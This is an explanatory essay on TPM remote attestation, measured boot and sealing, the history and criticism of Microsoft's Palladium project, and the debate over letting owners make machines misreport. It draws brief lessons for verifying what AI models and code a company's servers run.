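# What trusted computing and TPM attestation teach about verifying AI systems

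## How a computer reports what software it is running

Trusted computing is a set of techniques for finding out what software a computer has loaded without relying on that software's own report. Its central operation is remote attestation, in which a device's hardware signs a statement about the software the device has loaded and sends it to another party. The device is the attester, and the party that checks the statement is the verifier. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* gives a typical use, where a bank's computers might not interact with a system unless it is known to be in a good state. An outsider who wants to check which AI model a company's servers are running has much the same problem.

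Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA) in October 1999 to bring this to ordinary PCs. The alliance published its first specifications in January 2001, and the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) succeeded it in 2003. The TCG is best known for specifying the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or firmware module that stores keys and measurements and signs reports about them. Version 1.2 dates from 2003 (TCG, *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures*, dated 2 October 2003). TPM 2.0, a redesign incompatible with the older chips, was out by October 2014, the date on the TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2014).

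### Why the report comes from a separate chip

A computer running malicious code may give exactly the same answers about its software as one running trustworthy code. Matthew Garrett, a Linux developer, opens his slides *What does Remote Attestation buy you?* with this problem. Asking a lower layer doesn't help much, because an attacker may also have changed the operating system or the firmware under it. The solution is to start with code that software cannot change and to keep the results where later software cannot rewrite them.

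A computer relies mainly on three cryptographic tools to report what software it is running. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file that gives the same number. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce for a message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or chip.

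The TPM cannot read the PC's memory or disk, and it depends on the software to report what is running. These reports would be unreliable if each program reported on itself, so each program reports on the next one before that program starts.

### From power-on to the operating system

When the computer powers on, the processor starts at a fixed address and runs a small piece of firmware called the core root of trust for measurement. This code hashes the next part of the firmware and sends the hash to the TPM before handing over control. The firmware then does the same for the boot loader, which finds and starts the operating system. The boot loader hashes the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a kernel with the right additions can hash each program it launches. Each of these hashes, computed before the software runs or the data is used, is called a measurement.

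Nothing measures the first piece of code that runs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) defines a root of trust as an element that users have to trust because they could not detect its misbehaviour. If an attacker subverts the first measurement this code makes, no later measurement can be trusted, and the TPM's maker can't do anything about it. The PC's manufacturer has to protect the starting code, such as by making it impossible to rewrite.

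The TPM keeps measurements in Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs), of which a chip has between eight and twenty-four. No software can write a value of its choice into a PCR. Short of a reset, the only way to change one is the extend operation:

$$\text{PCR}_{new} = H(\text{PCR}_{old} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the new measurement, the two bars join the values end to end, and $H$ is the hash function.

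A toy version shows what this achieves. Let $H$ join two two-digit numbers and keep the remainder after division by 97. The register starts at 00, the firmware measures as 17, the boot loader as 42 and the kernel as 58. (A real PC spreads these over several registers.)

- 00 and 17 give 0017, remainder **17**.
- 17 and 42 give 1742, remainder **93**.
- 93 and 58 give 9358, remainder **46**.

A verifier who knows the three genuine components can do the same calculation and expect 46. Suppose an attacker has altered the boot loader, so that it measures as 43. The firmware records 43 before the altered loader runs, which leaves the register at 94. The loader then controls the machine, but it can't remove the entry because the TPM has no command for doing so. If the loader records the genuine kernel as normal, the register ends at 49 instead of 46, and the verifier can detect the change.

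The attacker's remaining option is to find an invented measurement that turns 94 into 46. Under the toy rule this is easy, because 55 works (9455 leaves a remainder of 46). Under SHA-256, the hash that TPM 2.0 chips commonly use, the attacker would need something like $2^{256}$ guesses. The record's safety therefore depends on both the one-way hash and the rule that each stage measures its successor before running it. *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Sailer, Zhang and colleagues, 2004) makes the same point about the Linux system it describes, where a malicious component gains control too late to hide that it was loaded.

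The register's final value also depends on the order in which components are recorded. If the kernel's 58 goes in before the boot loader's 42, the register goes through 17 and 12 and ends at 78, although the three components are the same. Firmware runs the same steps in the same order every time, so the manufacturer can publish one correct final value. But an operating system starts programs in an order that varies, so a register that covers them may never have a single correct value.

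*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) describes how the platform configuration registers (PCRs) are usually divided. Even-numbered registers mostly hold measurements of code, and odd-numbered ones hold measurements of its settings. For example, PCR 0 covers the firmware, PCR 1 covers the firmware's configuration, and PCR 4 covers the boot loader. PCR 10 holds the measurements Linux makes after it starts. A single register can record thousands of measurements, but dividing them among several lets an owner update one class of software without changing the values for the rest.

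Restarting the machine clears the registers but also runs the first firmware again, so software gains nothing by it. Someone with physical access might be able to clear them without restarting. *Challenges for Trusted Computing* (Balfe, Gallery and colleagues, 2008) discusses a fairly unsophisticated hardware attack that reset a TPM's registers without a reboot, after which an owner could fill them with the measurements of any software. Sailer and colleagues had assumed there would be no hardware attacks. That assumption matters little when a company checks its own laptops for malware, but it matters a lot when the verifier distrusts the owner.

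### How a verifier checks the report

A signed report of PCR values is a quote. Since a register holds only the compressed result of many measurements, the quote travels with a measurement log, an ordered list of everything that went into the registers since power-on. The exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, a nonce, and sends it with a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
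2. The TPM packages the current values of those PCRs with the nonce and signs the package with its attestation key, whose private half never leaves the chip.
3. The operating system returns the signed quote together with the measurement log.
4. The verifier checks the attestation key's certificate, which shows that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, and then the signature and the nonce. A wrong nonce suggests that somebody is replaying an old quote from before the machine went bad.
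5. The verifier replays the log, performing every extend operation itself from the starting value. The result has to equal the signed PCR value.
6. The verifier compares the log entries with its reference values, the measurements it already accepts as good, and decides what to do about entries it doesn't recognise.

The firmware and the operating system maintain the log. Nobody signs it and the TPM never receives it, so an attacker who controls the machine can edit it freely. But an edited log no longer replays to the value in the signed register. In the toy example, if an attacker changes the log entry 43 back to 42, the log replays to 46 while the signed register still reads 49.

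A dishonest attester could also write a document that looks like a quote and ask the TPM to sign it. To prevent this, the TPM begins every message it builds from its own internal state with a fixed marker, and it will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that begins the same way. The attester could instead pass the verifier's challenge to a second, healthy machine and return that machine's quote as its own. Every check on the list above would succeed, because the quote is real. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this on network equipment with two certificates that carry the same serial number, one for the key that secures the connection and one for the attestation key. The shared serial number raises no privacy concern on a router, but it would on a private person's PC, and the permanent endorsement key inside each TPM raises the same concern.

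A quote covers what the machine has loaded up to that moment, so a verifier might ask for one before a transaction and another after it. Sailer and colleagues point out that an attacker could still compromise the machine just after the first quote, tamper with the transaction, and reboot into a clean state in time for the second. Their remedy uses a TPM counter that goes up at every boot and never goes down. If the kernel records the counter's value in the log, the verifier can check that the later log begins with the whole earlier log. A reboot in between would break this match. Neither the quotes nor the counter can detect an attacker who changes a running program in memory, because the measurement describes the file as it was when loaded. Fedorkow and colleagues leave the continuous checking of running memory to other researchers.

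### Recording, refusing, sealing and isolating

The process described so far is called measured boot, also known as trusted or authenticated boot. It records what software ran but doesn't block any of it. Under the Trusted Computing Group's philosophy, a platform may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately.

Secure boot is a different mechanism with a similar name, in which each stage checks a digital signature on the next and refuses to run code that lacks a valid one. An early version for PCs, William Arbaugh's AEGIS, aborted startup when a check failed. Secure boot protects the user's machine but produces no evidence for anyone elsewhere. A PC can use both mechanisms, and PCR 7 records which keys and settings secure boot used. Sailer and colleagues chose to record software rather than block it because a server has many remote verifiers with different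 requirements, and it can't refuse to start whenever one of them would object. They also note that outsiders who could set the startup rules could keep the machine from starting at all.

Sealing uses the registers locally. The TPM encrypts a secret, usually a key, and will decrypt it only when chosen PCRs hold chosen values. BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, works this way, and is the example in Garrett's 2013 post (mjg59, *A short introduction to TPMs*). If a thief boots a laptop with an altered boot loader, the registers differ, the TPM withholds the disk key, and BitLocker asks for a recovery key. Choosing the registers takes some judgement, because a harmless change to a firmware setting locks the disk if the owner includes PCR 1, and an attacker can replace the firmware unnoticed if the owner leaves out PCR 0. Sealing is tractable because the TPM only has to compare the current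 values with the ones the owner chose, so nobody has to know what a good PC looks like in general.

An ordinary PC runs so much software that it is hard to verify. The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software whose failure would break the security claim, and on a general-purpose machine it can include the whole operating system. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a processor that is isolated from the rest of the machine and can attest to the code loaded into it. If the isolation holds, a verifier needs to judge only the enclave's code and the hardware that protects it. Balfe and colleagues saw a similar benefit in the isolation technologies of 2008, which split a PC into separate compartments. A verifier might then need to check only the boot software, the isolation layer and the relevant compartment.

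### The sense in which PC attestation failed

By July 2007 almost all of the US Department of Defense required a TPM in its new PCs, and the chip has since spread to nearly every PC. Remote attestation works where the verifier knows in advance what each machine should be running. Fedorkow and colleagues wrote their attestation procedure for routers, switches and firewalls. They assume that the manufacturer installs the identity keys at the factory, the software supplier publishes signed reference values, and nobody objects to the device revealing its serial number.

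Garrett wrote in 2013 that there was no workable general-purpose remote attestation, the kind that could verify what software a stranger's PC is running. Many computers had no TPM, most TPMs lacked the certificate that would prove them genuine, and no public authority certified attestation keys. In the same post, he did see uses for attestation at companies that allow only their own machines onto the network, and for cloud operators that check a server before giving it work.

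Some of those gaps had narrowed by the time of Garrett's later slides, where he treats the manufacturer's certificate as a normal feature of a TPM. He still asks hardware and operating system vendors to publish the hashes of what they ship, and calls for agreement on what to measure. He notes that a few vendors gave the expected value of PCR 0 in their README files. Every update makes the task harder because it creates new hashes that somebody has to recognise.

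A TPM can sign an accurate report of a PC's software, and a verifier can confirm that the report is authentic. Attestation largely failed at the next step, in which a stranger decides whether to trust an arbitrary PC based on its list of hashes. I put little of the blame on the cryptography.

 The trouble lay in knowing what the hashes meant.

An AI verifier would want to know which code a server runs, on which chips, with which model and which data. The code includes the program that trains or serves the model and all the firmware and drivers beneath it. For the chips, the verifier would need certificates for the AI accelerators and the host computer, plus evidence that they are all in the same machine. Otherwise, a healthy server could supply the evidence for a different one. The model is simple to measure because the extend operation accepts the hash of a weights file just as it accepts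 the hash of a program. A match would show which file the server loaded, but not how the model behaves. Data is harder to verify because the hash of a training set is meaningful only to a verifier who has examined that set or trusts someone who has. User requests are harder still because nobody can predict their contents, so the verifier has no reference value to compare them with. Sailer and colleagues made this point about web servers in 2004.

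## Microsoft's Palladium and the fight over copy protection

Microsoft wanted to avoid judging a whole PC by its hashes. Its Palladium project, which became public in 2002, would have left Windows unmeasured and attested only to a small protected system running beside it. The project grew out of an effort to stop people from copying DVDs, and by 2005 Microsoft had reduced it to disk encryption.

### Where the project came from

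Around 1997 Peter Biddle, who represented Microsoft in industry groups working on DVD copy protection, began thinking about how to protect data on somebody else's computer. This account comes from notes that Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote in July 2002 after attending a Microsoft briefing. Hettinga (2002) forwarded the notes to a mailing list in *Palladium summary?*. Schoen asked readers to treat them as his own impressions, not as statements by Microsoft.

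Biddle doubted that software alone could enforce DRM (digital rights management, technical limits on what a user can do with purchased content), because a PC user can extract the content with a debugger or an emulator. He also decided that "a blob is a blob", meaning that a machine need not treat a film differently from a medical record. In both cases one party gives data to another and wants to enforce a rule about its use, so a technology that worked for one would work for the other.

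The early work was on copy protection for films. Adam Barr, who worked on Windows 2000, later recalled that Biddle's group approached him about "Trusted Windows", a plan to keep people from copying DVDs. Butler Lampson, a Microsoft researcher, proposed a hypervisor, a layer of software that lets two operating systems share one machine. The hypervisor would run a small system for playing DVDs alongside Windows 2000. In 1999 Lampson, Paul England and John DeTreville filed patents on a "digital rights management operating system", which Lampson has since said were for the project that became Palladium. By the time of those filings, Biddle and his colleagues had come to think that the design suited privacy and security better than copy protection. Microsoft formally approved the project in October 2001.

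### A second, smaller system beside Windows

The design centred on a small security kernel called the Nexus, which ran in memory that Windows could not read. In 2002 Microsoft's engineers called it the "nub" or the Trusted Operating Root. Trusted parts of programs, called Nexus Computing Agents, ran on top of it. A developer who wanted this protection had to split a program into an agent and an ordinary Windows program. In banking software, for instance, the agent might hold the customer's key and confirm each payment, while the Windows program handled the menus and help pages. Agents could call only a limited set of functions, because the Windows programming interface had grown over many years and was too complex to audit properly for security bugs.

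Schoen, in *Trusted Computing*, follows Microsoft in dividing the features into four groups:

- Curtained memory keeps programs from reading or changing one another's memory. Windows itself can't look inside, and neither can add-in cards that normally read memory directly.
- Secure input and output gives an agent a protected path from the keyboard and to the screen, so that a keystroke logger or a screen-capture program gets nothing. The first version did not cover sound, and a user could still have recorded the audio of a film.
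- Sealed storage encrypts data so that only the same software on the same machine can decrypt it.
- Remote attestation covers only the protected software, not the rest of the PC.

Sealing worked much as it does on a TPM, but with a single hash in place of a set of registers. A security coprocessor, which did the TPM's job, encrypted the data with a secret key that never left it:

$$C = E_K(r \,\|\, n \,\|\, d)$$

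Here $d$ is the data, $n$ is the hash of the Nexus that may read it, $r$ is a random number and $K$ is the machine's own key. To unseal $C$, the coprocessor decrypted it and compared $n$ with the hash of the Nexus then running. If the two differed, it discarded the data. On another machine the decryption failed because the key was different. The random number protected privacy. Without it, sealing an empty file would always have given the same result on the same PC, and a website could have used that result to track the machine.

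A user could restart the PC with a debugger running underneath everything else. The debugger would work, but the Nexus hash would no longer match, so the coprocessor would not unseal anything. This protects a private diary from a virus, but also a rented film from the person who rented it. Schneier, in *Trusted Computing Best Practices*, calls trusted computing a double-edged sword because a system that keeps spyware out of a user's files might also stop the user from copying audio and video.

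According to Schoen's briefing notes, the first version of Palladium required changes to the processor, the motherboard's chipset, the input devices and the graphics hardware, plus the new coprocessor. Biddle (2002), in *Re: dangers of TCPA/palladium*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, wrote that the existing TPM, version 1.1, lacked basic operations that Palladium needed and had a different privacy model. The Trusted Computing Group then designed version 1.2 with Microsoft's requirements in mind, so the chip that spread to PCs has some features designed for Palladium, which never shipped.

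### How one hash could stand in for many

Palladium measured only the Nexus, whereas measured boot covers everything from the firmware to the operating system. Biddle explained that the design treated the firmware and even the privileged parts of Windows as untrusted, and that the Nexus could load after Windows had started, possibly days later.

It may seem odd that untrusted software could start a trusted system. The reason it could is that Windows would only ask for the Nexus, and the hardware would do the measuring. The processor switched to a new mode, the hardware put the machine into a known state, and the coprocessor stored the hash of the Nexus where no software could alter it. From then on the processor kept all other software out of the Nexus's memory. A virus in Windows could perhaps stop the Nexus from loading, but it couldn't load a false one and report the genuine hash. (Schoen's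 briefing notes have the Nexus loading before the operating system's kernel rather than after it. Both accounts leave Windows out of the measurement.)

Suppose a bank wanted to check a customer's PC. The hardware would identify the Nexus, and the Nexus would identify the agent. The bank would need a reference value for each. Microsoft planned to publish the Nexus's source code for anyone to inspect, and the bank could have written the agent itself. A Windows update, a new printer driver or a game would change neither value, whereas on a conventional TPM any of them could have added an unfamiliar hash to the log.

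Outsiders also learned less about the user from the narrower report. Biddle pointed out that a service could insist on a particular application, but had no reliable way to find out what else was running, and so could not refuse to deal with that application because of another program.

An owner could still attack Palladium physically by replacing the PC's memory with memory that an outside circuit could read. Schoen had discussed this attack with Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge. Biddle accepted that hardware could always give Palladium false information, and thought extensive tamper resistance was a waste of effort for most PCs. His view is reasonable if the threat is a virus, but much less so if it is the owner, who can change the PC's hardware.

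Palladium made the verifier's list short by giving software firms more code to write. *Microsoft Palladium* (2014), which appears to be a repost of Microsoft's 2002 white paper, promises that existing programs and drivers would keep running exactly as before, but without any of the new protection. To benefit, a firm had to work out which part of its program needed protecting and write an agent for it.

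### What the critics said, and what the design allowed

About 37 companies reviewed Palladium's design under a non-disclosure agreement in April 2002, and Steven Levy revealed the project in *Newsweek* that June. His article mentioned protection against junk mail and malicious software, and gave the example of a Word document that people could read for only a week. Microsoft later called such claims hyperbole, because Palladium would only be a platform on which developers could build such features. John Manferdelli, one of the project's leaders, said in July that neither Palladium nor DRM would require the other.

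The reaction was largely hostile. *Trusted Computing* (Hinde, 2004), a master's thesis on the debate, describes angry protests from many quarters, more of them against Microsoft's proposal than the hardware alliance's. Microsoft had recently been through a major antitrust case, and many people took Palladium for another attempt to protect its dominance. *Palladium: Blessing or Curse?* (Bragg, 2003) quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who found a lot to like in the design but feared a future in which "our computers are no longer our computers".

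Anderson wrote the most widely read attack, an FAQ about the TCPA and Palladium. He alleged that content companies and other outsiders would be able to remotely monitor or delete data on users' machines, and that lists of revoked certificates would determine which files people could copy. He compared this to the Soviet Union's efforts to register typewriters. He also claimed that the TPM could control which programs ran, and named it the "Fritz chip" after Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings, who had just proposed a law on DRM. Richard Stallman, the founder of the Free Software Foundation, alleged that the technology was meant to enforce DRM and stop users from running unlicensed software.

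David Safford of IBM Research answered Anderson in 2002. He wrote that the powers Anderson described did not exist in any specification, and that many were outside what a trusted platform was meant to do. He was defending the TPM specifically, which cannot stop a program. Microsoft published its own answers for Palladium, stating that the system had no mechanism for filtering content or searching for illegal files and would impose no policy the user had not approved.

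I think Safford and Microsoft had the better argument about the specific powers. Schoen, himself a critic, agreed that neither the TPM nor Palladium would inherently stop anyone from using a particular operating system, program or file, and that neither required a mechanism for spying on users. The security came from isolating programs, so there was no need to ban any.

Microsoft's point about user approval was weaker than it sounded, because a website could refuse to serve any user who declined to attest. Schoen's example is MSN, Microsoft's own web service, which briefly turned away browsers made by other companies. People got around this by setting their browsers to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Routine attestation would have blocked this workaround, because users could withhold the identity of their software but not falsify it. Similarly, anyone could write a Nexus, but if banks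 and film companies accepted only Microsoft's, few people would find it practical to run another.

Anderson was also right that an employee who wanted to leak a document to a reporter might find that the reporter's PC could not decrypt it. According to Schoen's briefing notes, sealed data would by default stay on the machine that sealed it. The software that sealed the data chose whether to forbid any move to another PC, allow one with the local user's password, or require a third party's consent. The critics had therefore overstated what outsiders could do to a PC directly, but outsiders could still set conditions for dealing with it. Biddle insisted that the owner kept root control, but conceded that part of the dispute was about suspicion of intent, which only time could settle.

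Schoen wanted to remove that power by letting an owner who was physically present override the machine. The blog Freedom to Tinker objected that other people often have physical access too.

### The engineers' own doubts about DRM

Four of Palladium's engineers, Biddle, England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, explained why they didn't believe DRM would stop piracy in a 2002 paper, "The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution". They assumed that some buyers of any popular film or song will manage to get it into a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link them to one another. One unprotected copy is then enough to defeat the protection, because file-sharing networks (the "darknet" of the title) will carry it to everyone else.

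Palladium would have made the first step harder without preventing it. An attack on one machine's hardware probably would not have worked on other machines, and the attacker could not have published it as a simple download. But the extracted film would have been an ordinary file that anyone could play on any PC. Microsoft had no plan to block such files, and Schoen understood from the briefing that it would keep supporting unprotected formats such as MP3.

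The paper caused trouble inside Microsoft, and Biddle has said the company almost fired him over it. It also makes it hard to believe the critics' simplest story, that the engineers built Palladium because they expected it to defeat piracy. But a system that fails to stop pirates can still restrict people who paid for their films, and a company may want those restrictions for its own commercial reasons. Researchers at Harvard added in 2003 that the same technology could help people share copyrighted files securely over peer-to-peer networks, since attestation would work as well for them as for a film studio.

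The prediction about PCs has held, at least for the TPM. Stallman had expected the chip to enforce DRM, but in 2015 he wrote that it "has proved a total failure" for that purpose and that there were reasons to think using it for DRM would never be feasible. Closed devices such as game consoles did enforce DRM with related methods.

### From demonstration to BitLocker

In January 2003 Microsoft renamed the project the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, or NGSCB. Mario Juarez, a project manager, said another company had acquired rights to the name Palladium. He admitted that the old name had become controversial but denied that Microsoft had dropped it to escape criticism.

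Microsoft first showed the system publicly in May 2003 at WinHEC, its conference for hardware makers. In the demonstration, the system kept an attacker from reading data in memory, detected an altered application, and stopped a remote-control program from capturing an instant-messaging conversation. Microsoft ran the demonstration on software that imitated the hardware, because too little of the hardware existed. The company said it did not expect wide adoption in the first year and that support for servers would come later.

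In October, developers received a preview version so they could try writing agents. Microsoft now said that the first release would concentrate on business uses, such as signing documents and viewing confidential data, and that a later release, for which it gave no date, would address consumers. The plan for the first release no longer included playing films and music at home, the uses that had caused most of the alarm.

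Microsoft announced a redesign at the next WinHEC, in May 2004. The new design would protect Windows and its components more directly, along with existing applications, which would not have to be rewritten to benefit. Some news reports took this to mean that the project was dead, which Microsoft denied. In April 2005 the company cut the project back again, so that the next version of Windows, Vista, would include only a feature called Secure Startup, which became BitLocker.

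BitLocker combined two parts of the 2004 plan. One, codenamed Cornerstone, protected the key to a laptop's data from a thief who started the machine with another operating system. The other checked the startup files and withheld the key if they had changed. BitLocker has no Nexus and no agents. It relies on sealing, so nobody outside the PC has to judge a report.

Critics remained suspicious of the project even in this form. Anderson told a British parliamentary committee in 2006 that manufacturers were adding TPMs to support DRM and to let software companies lock in their customers. Schneier thought BitLocker was not a DRM system but could easily become one if programs allowed their files to be stored only on BitLocker drives.

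### Why Microsoft retreated

The reluctance of software firms has the strongest evidence behind it. Microsoft said in 2004 that it was revising the system because customers and independent developers did not want to rewrite their programs, as Joris Evers reported from the conference for *Network World*. The change Microsoft made is consistent with that explanation, and Martin Reynolds of the research firm Gartner praised the decision because the new version would be simpler for developers. Their reluctance was a problem for the central idea of the design. A small trusted system spares the verifier from judging Windows only if developers move their sensitive code into it, and they saw too little reason to do so.

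Hardware was also a documented difficulty, though the evidence covers less of the system. In slides for the 2004 conference, Microsoft's David Wooten described a significant revision of secure input because of its cost, hardware requirements and usability problems. A year earlier, Biddle had called hardware makers' support vital, but Microsoft was still demonstrating on emulated machines. A protected path from keyboard to screen requires several manufacturers to change their products at about the same time, and none gains much by going first.

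Vista's schedule best explains the 2005 cut. Vista had been delayed repeatedly and its development restarted, and Microsoft wanted to release it in 2006. Reports from that April, including one by Evers for *Computerworld*, describe Microsoft postponing most of its security plan to get Windows out. BitLocker was the part that could ship in time, because it required no work from application developers and could use the TPMs that PC makers were already installing.

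The evidence that public opposition helped end the project comes mainly from Biddle, who led it and knew things that outsiders did not. He wrote in 2008 that negative perception had contributed more than anything else to the project's end. He had met the hostility in person. Joho the Blog's *Microsoft Palladium* (2002) describes him staying good-natured under heavy criticism at a conference that October. But he was writing three years after the cut and after leaving Microsoft, and a project's leader may find it easier to blame its reputation than its design. Microsoft, by contrast, said in 2004 that the negative reaction had gradually faded after mid-2003 and that several large companies were interested, although it had its own reasons for saying so.

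Vista is a further reason to doubt that Microsoft gave up Palladium mainly because people objected to DRM. It shipped with DRM for films, which a company swayed by those objections would probably have hesitated to include. Schneier, in *DRM in Windows Vista*, rejects Microsoft's claim that Hollywood had left it no choice, given that Microsoft held about 95% of the operating system market.

That doesn't rule out Biddle's explanation. Microsoft could add DRM to Vista largely on its own, whereas Palladium needed chip makers and software firms to invest voluntarily, and a bad reputation may have made them less willing. Companies also seldom admit giving in to critics, so Microsoft's silence about this proves little. I suspect that opposition made a difficult project harder to sell, but that Microsoft would have had to scale it back by 2005 even if the press had been friendly.

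## Should an owner be able to make the machine misreport?

Remote attestation outlived Palladium because the TPM also offers it. Seth Schoen thought it was the part of trusted computing most open to abuse, but he didn't want to remove it. In a 2003 paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), he proposed letting owners make their own computers send false reports, a feature he called owner override. His argument depends on whether a report helps the owner. A bank and its customer both benefit if a report reveals a virus on her PC, but if the report shows which browser she has chosen, the bank may use that against her.

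### Why a service's ignorance can protect the user

Schoen's argument has four steps:

1. Services have no reliable way to know what software their users run, so they can't force anyone to run the software they prefer.
2. Attestation would give them a reliable way.
3. An owner may decline to attest, but this freedom is worth little if a service turns away everyone who declines.
4. Owners should therefore control what the report contains, and not just whether to send it.

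Some online banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but they couldn't detect other browsers that identified themselves as Internet Explorer, as some had done to get into MSN. Samba, a free file server, also works because Windows PCs can't tell it from Microsoft's product. Its developers studied how Windows file servers communicate and wrote a substitute that behaves the same way. If Windows required file servers to provide an attestation, Microsoft could lock Samba out permanently. Instant-messaging companies had often tried to block rival programs from their networks, usually with only temporary success, and attestation might have made those blocks permanent.

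*EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8* (Schoen, 2003), sent to Intel that December, compared the situation to a secret ballot, borrowing the point from the economist Thomas Schelling. Voters who cannot prove how they voted are hard to bribe or threaten. Similarly, nobody can punish a PC owner for her choice of software if she cannot prove what it is.

*EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (Schoen, 2004) also argues that attestation could hurt rivals without anyone intending it. Samba's developers made it compatible with Microsoft's software without Microsoft having to do anything. Under attestation, whoever runs the other machine would first have to examine Samba and decide that it is safe. Schoen thought this research might cost millions of dollars in some cases, and the people paying for it would have the least to gain. Less popular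 software would then work with fewer services and become even less popular.

### How the override would work

Schoen's *Linux Journal* article *Give TCPA an Owner Override* describes how an owner who is physically present could force the TPM to sign a quote as if the PCRs held values of her choice. She would also have to supply her owner's credentials, which partly addresses Freedom to Tinker's worry about other people with physical access. A company owns its employees' PCs, so it would hold the credentials and could still enforce its rules on them.

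In the toy example, an altered boot loader left the register at 49 when the verifier expected 46. Suppose the owner altered the loader herself. She tells the TPM to sign 46 and edits the log to show the genuine loader. The log now replays to the signed value, the nonce is fresh and the signature is real, so the verifier finds nothing wrong. A virus could edit the log too, but if the override required pressing a button on the case, the virus couldn't use it. The TPM would sign 49, and the verifier would notice. A matching report would therefore mean that nobody had changed the software without the owner's knowledge.

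Schoen did not specify how long a false report would last. If the TPM kept signing 46 no matter what changed, a virus that arrived the next day would also go unnoticed. *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms* (Kursawe and Stüble, 2003) proposed a similar idea at about the same time that avoids this problem. Its TPM would substitute a value only when the true value exactly matched the one the owner had registered. The owner of the toy PC would tell it to report 46 in place of 49. If a virus then changed the kernel's measurement from 58 to 59, the register would end at 50, and the TPM would report 50 because the substitution applies only to 49.

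A fraudster might still talk an owner into using the feature. Kursawe and Stüble wrote that this must never be possible, but didn't explain how to prevent it. Schoen acknowledged in 2004 that nobody had yet done the necessary research on the user interface.

Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a blog post that otherwise praised Schoen's accuracy, gave the most detailed critique. It compared the override to fixing certificates by letting anyone forge them, and questioned what use attestation would still have. Attestation would still be useful when the owner and the verifier want the same thing, such as keeping a virus out of a bank account, but the critique is correct for a verifier that distrusts the owner.

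The blog suggested that EFF ask for attestation to be removed, and a year later Schoen listed removal among his options. Instead of relying on attestation, the owner would start the PC from a disk she trusted and seal a secret. The PC could recover the secret later only if its software had not changed, so recovering it would show that the software was intact. But only the owner would know that the secret had been sealed to software she trusted, so other people would be convinced only if they trusted her.

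### Whether declining is a real choice

Some trusted computing developers answered that attestation was voluntary, since an owner could turn off the TPM or refuse a particular request. Unlimited Freedom added the economic argument that attestation could make new services possible by protecting their data better, so the same services might not exist without it. It also argued that anyone who disliked a service's conditions could go without it, and that if enough people disliked them, a competitor could profit by dropping those conditions.

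This works well for a service that doesn't exist yet, but less well for a bank that already accepts every browser. Once most of its customers can attest, the bank may require attestation, and a customer with an unusual browser would lose access she used to have. Schoen pointed out to Intel that other people's decisions to opt in would leave this customer worse off. Competition doesn't always help her, because some services have no close substitute.

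In principles published in May 2005, the TCG described the TPM as opt-in and said that forcing people to use it was inappropriate. But Stanford CIS (2005), a Stanford centre for internet law, noted that the group had no way to enforce this and relied heavily on notices and market forces. An earlier draft had allowed coercion where it was "completely appropriate", and suggested that a bank that didn't insist on attestation might soon become insolvent. Schoen replied that no bank was insisting on it and that the banks had survived.

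The same dispute arose in 2023, when Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a way for websites to request attestations from browsers. EFF's *WEI?* objected that users could refuse to send a report but could no longer send an altered one. The engineers were considering a "holdback", in which Chrome would send no report from a small percentage of the computers able to give one. A website that blocked everyone without a report would then lose some ordinary Chrome users, which might discourage it from doing so.

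EFF doubted this would work, because many sites would accept the loss and Google's advertising business would benefit from keeping the percentage small. By September the proposers had conceded that neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain the holdback, according to minutes from W3C (2023), the web's main standards body. That supports Schoen on voluntariness, because the right to refuse needed a special mechanism to protect it, and the mechanism was unlikely to last.

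The Internet Architecture Board (IAB 2023) took a position between the two sides. It considered attestation valuable for services that deliberately restrict access, but inappropriate for openly accessible ones. It said an open service that used attestation against fraud should offer a clear fallback for people who could not attest. People could then decline to attest and still use the service, but only if services followed the advice.

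Public opposition ended Google's proposal, according to EFF. On PCs, the mass lockouts that Schoen feared had mostly failed to appear in the twenty years before the proposal, even though owners had no override. This is more likely because services had no practical way to judge strangers' PCs than because of public opposition. Unlimited Freedom had warned in 2003 that attestation needed a worldwide system of certificates and might never become as popular as its supporters hoped or its critics feared.

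### The lock-in that an override would miss

Unlimited Freedom also argued that Schoen had blamed the wrong feature. A word processor could seal a user's documents so that no rival program could open them, without sending a report to anyone. Stefan Bechtold, in *Owner Override*, a post on his legal blog, described how an online service could do something similar. The service could deal only with programs that hold a certain secret, and use sealing to keep that secret inside its own program.

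Schoen's paper contains a partial answer. Without a reliable report, the service can't distinguish its own program on a real PC from a copy in an emulator, where the owner can read the secret. Misreporting would therefore help an owner who planned ahead, but not one who had used the word processor normally for years and now wanted to switch. Her documents would already be sealed, and a false quote wouldn't open them because the TPM checks the real registers before unsealing anything.

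Kursawe and Stüble would have gone further by letting an owner choose to know the storage root key, the TPM key that protects everything sealed on the machine. She could then decrypt her data whether or not the TPM would unseal it. The machine's measurements would show that she had made this choice, so outsiders could take it into account.

### What Schoen was willing to lose

Schoen conceded that an override would rule out some useful applications. Nobody who distrusted a computer's owner could rely on the computer, because the owner could always make it report that it was running the expected software. An inspector of an AI company's servers would have the same problem if the company held the override.

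An override would, for example, undermine attestation as a defense against cheating in online games. A game program often holds information that the player shouldn't see, such as where an opponent is hiding, and a player can modify the program to reveal it. Attestation could let the game's server admit only unmodified copies. With an override, a player could run a modified copy and have the machine report the original.

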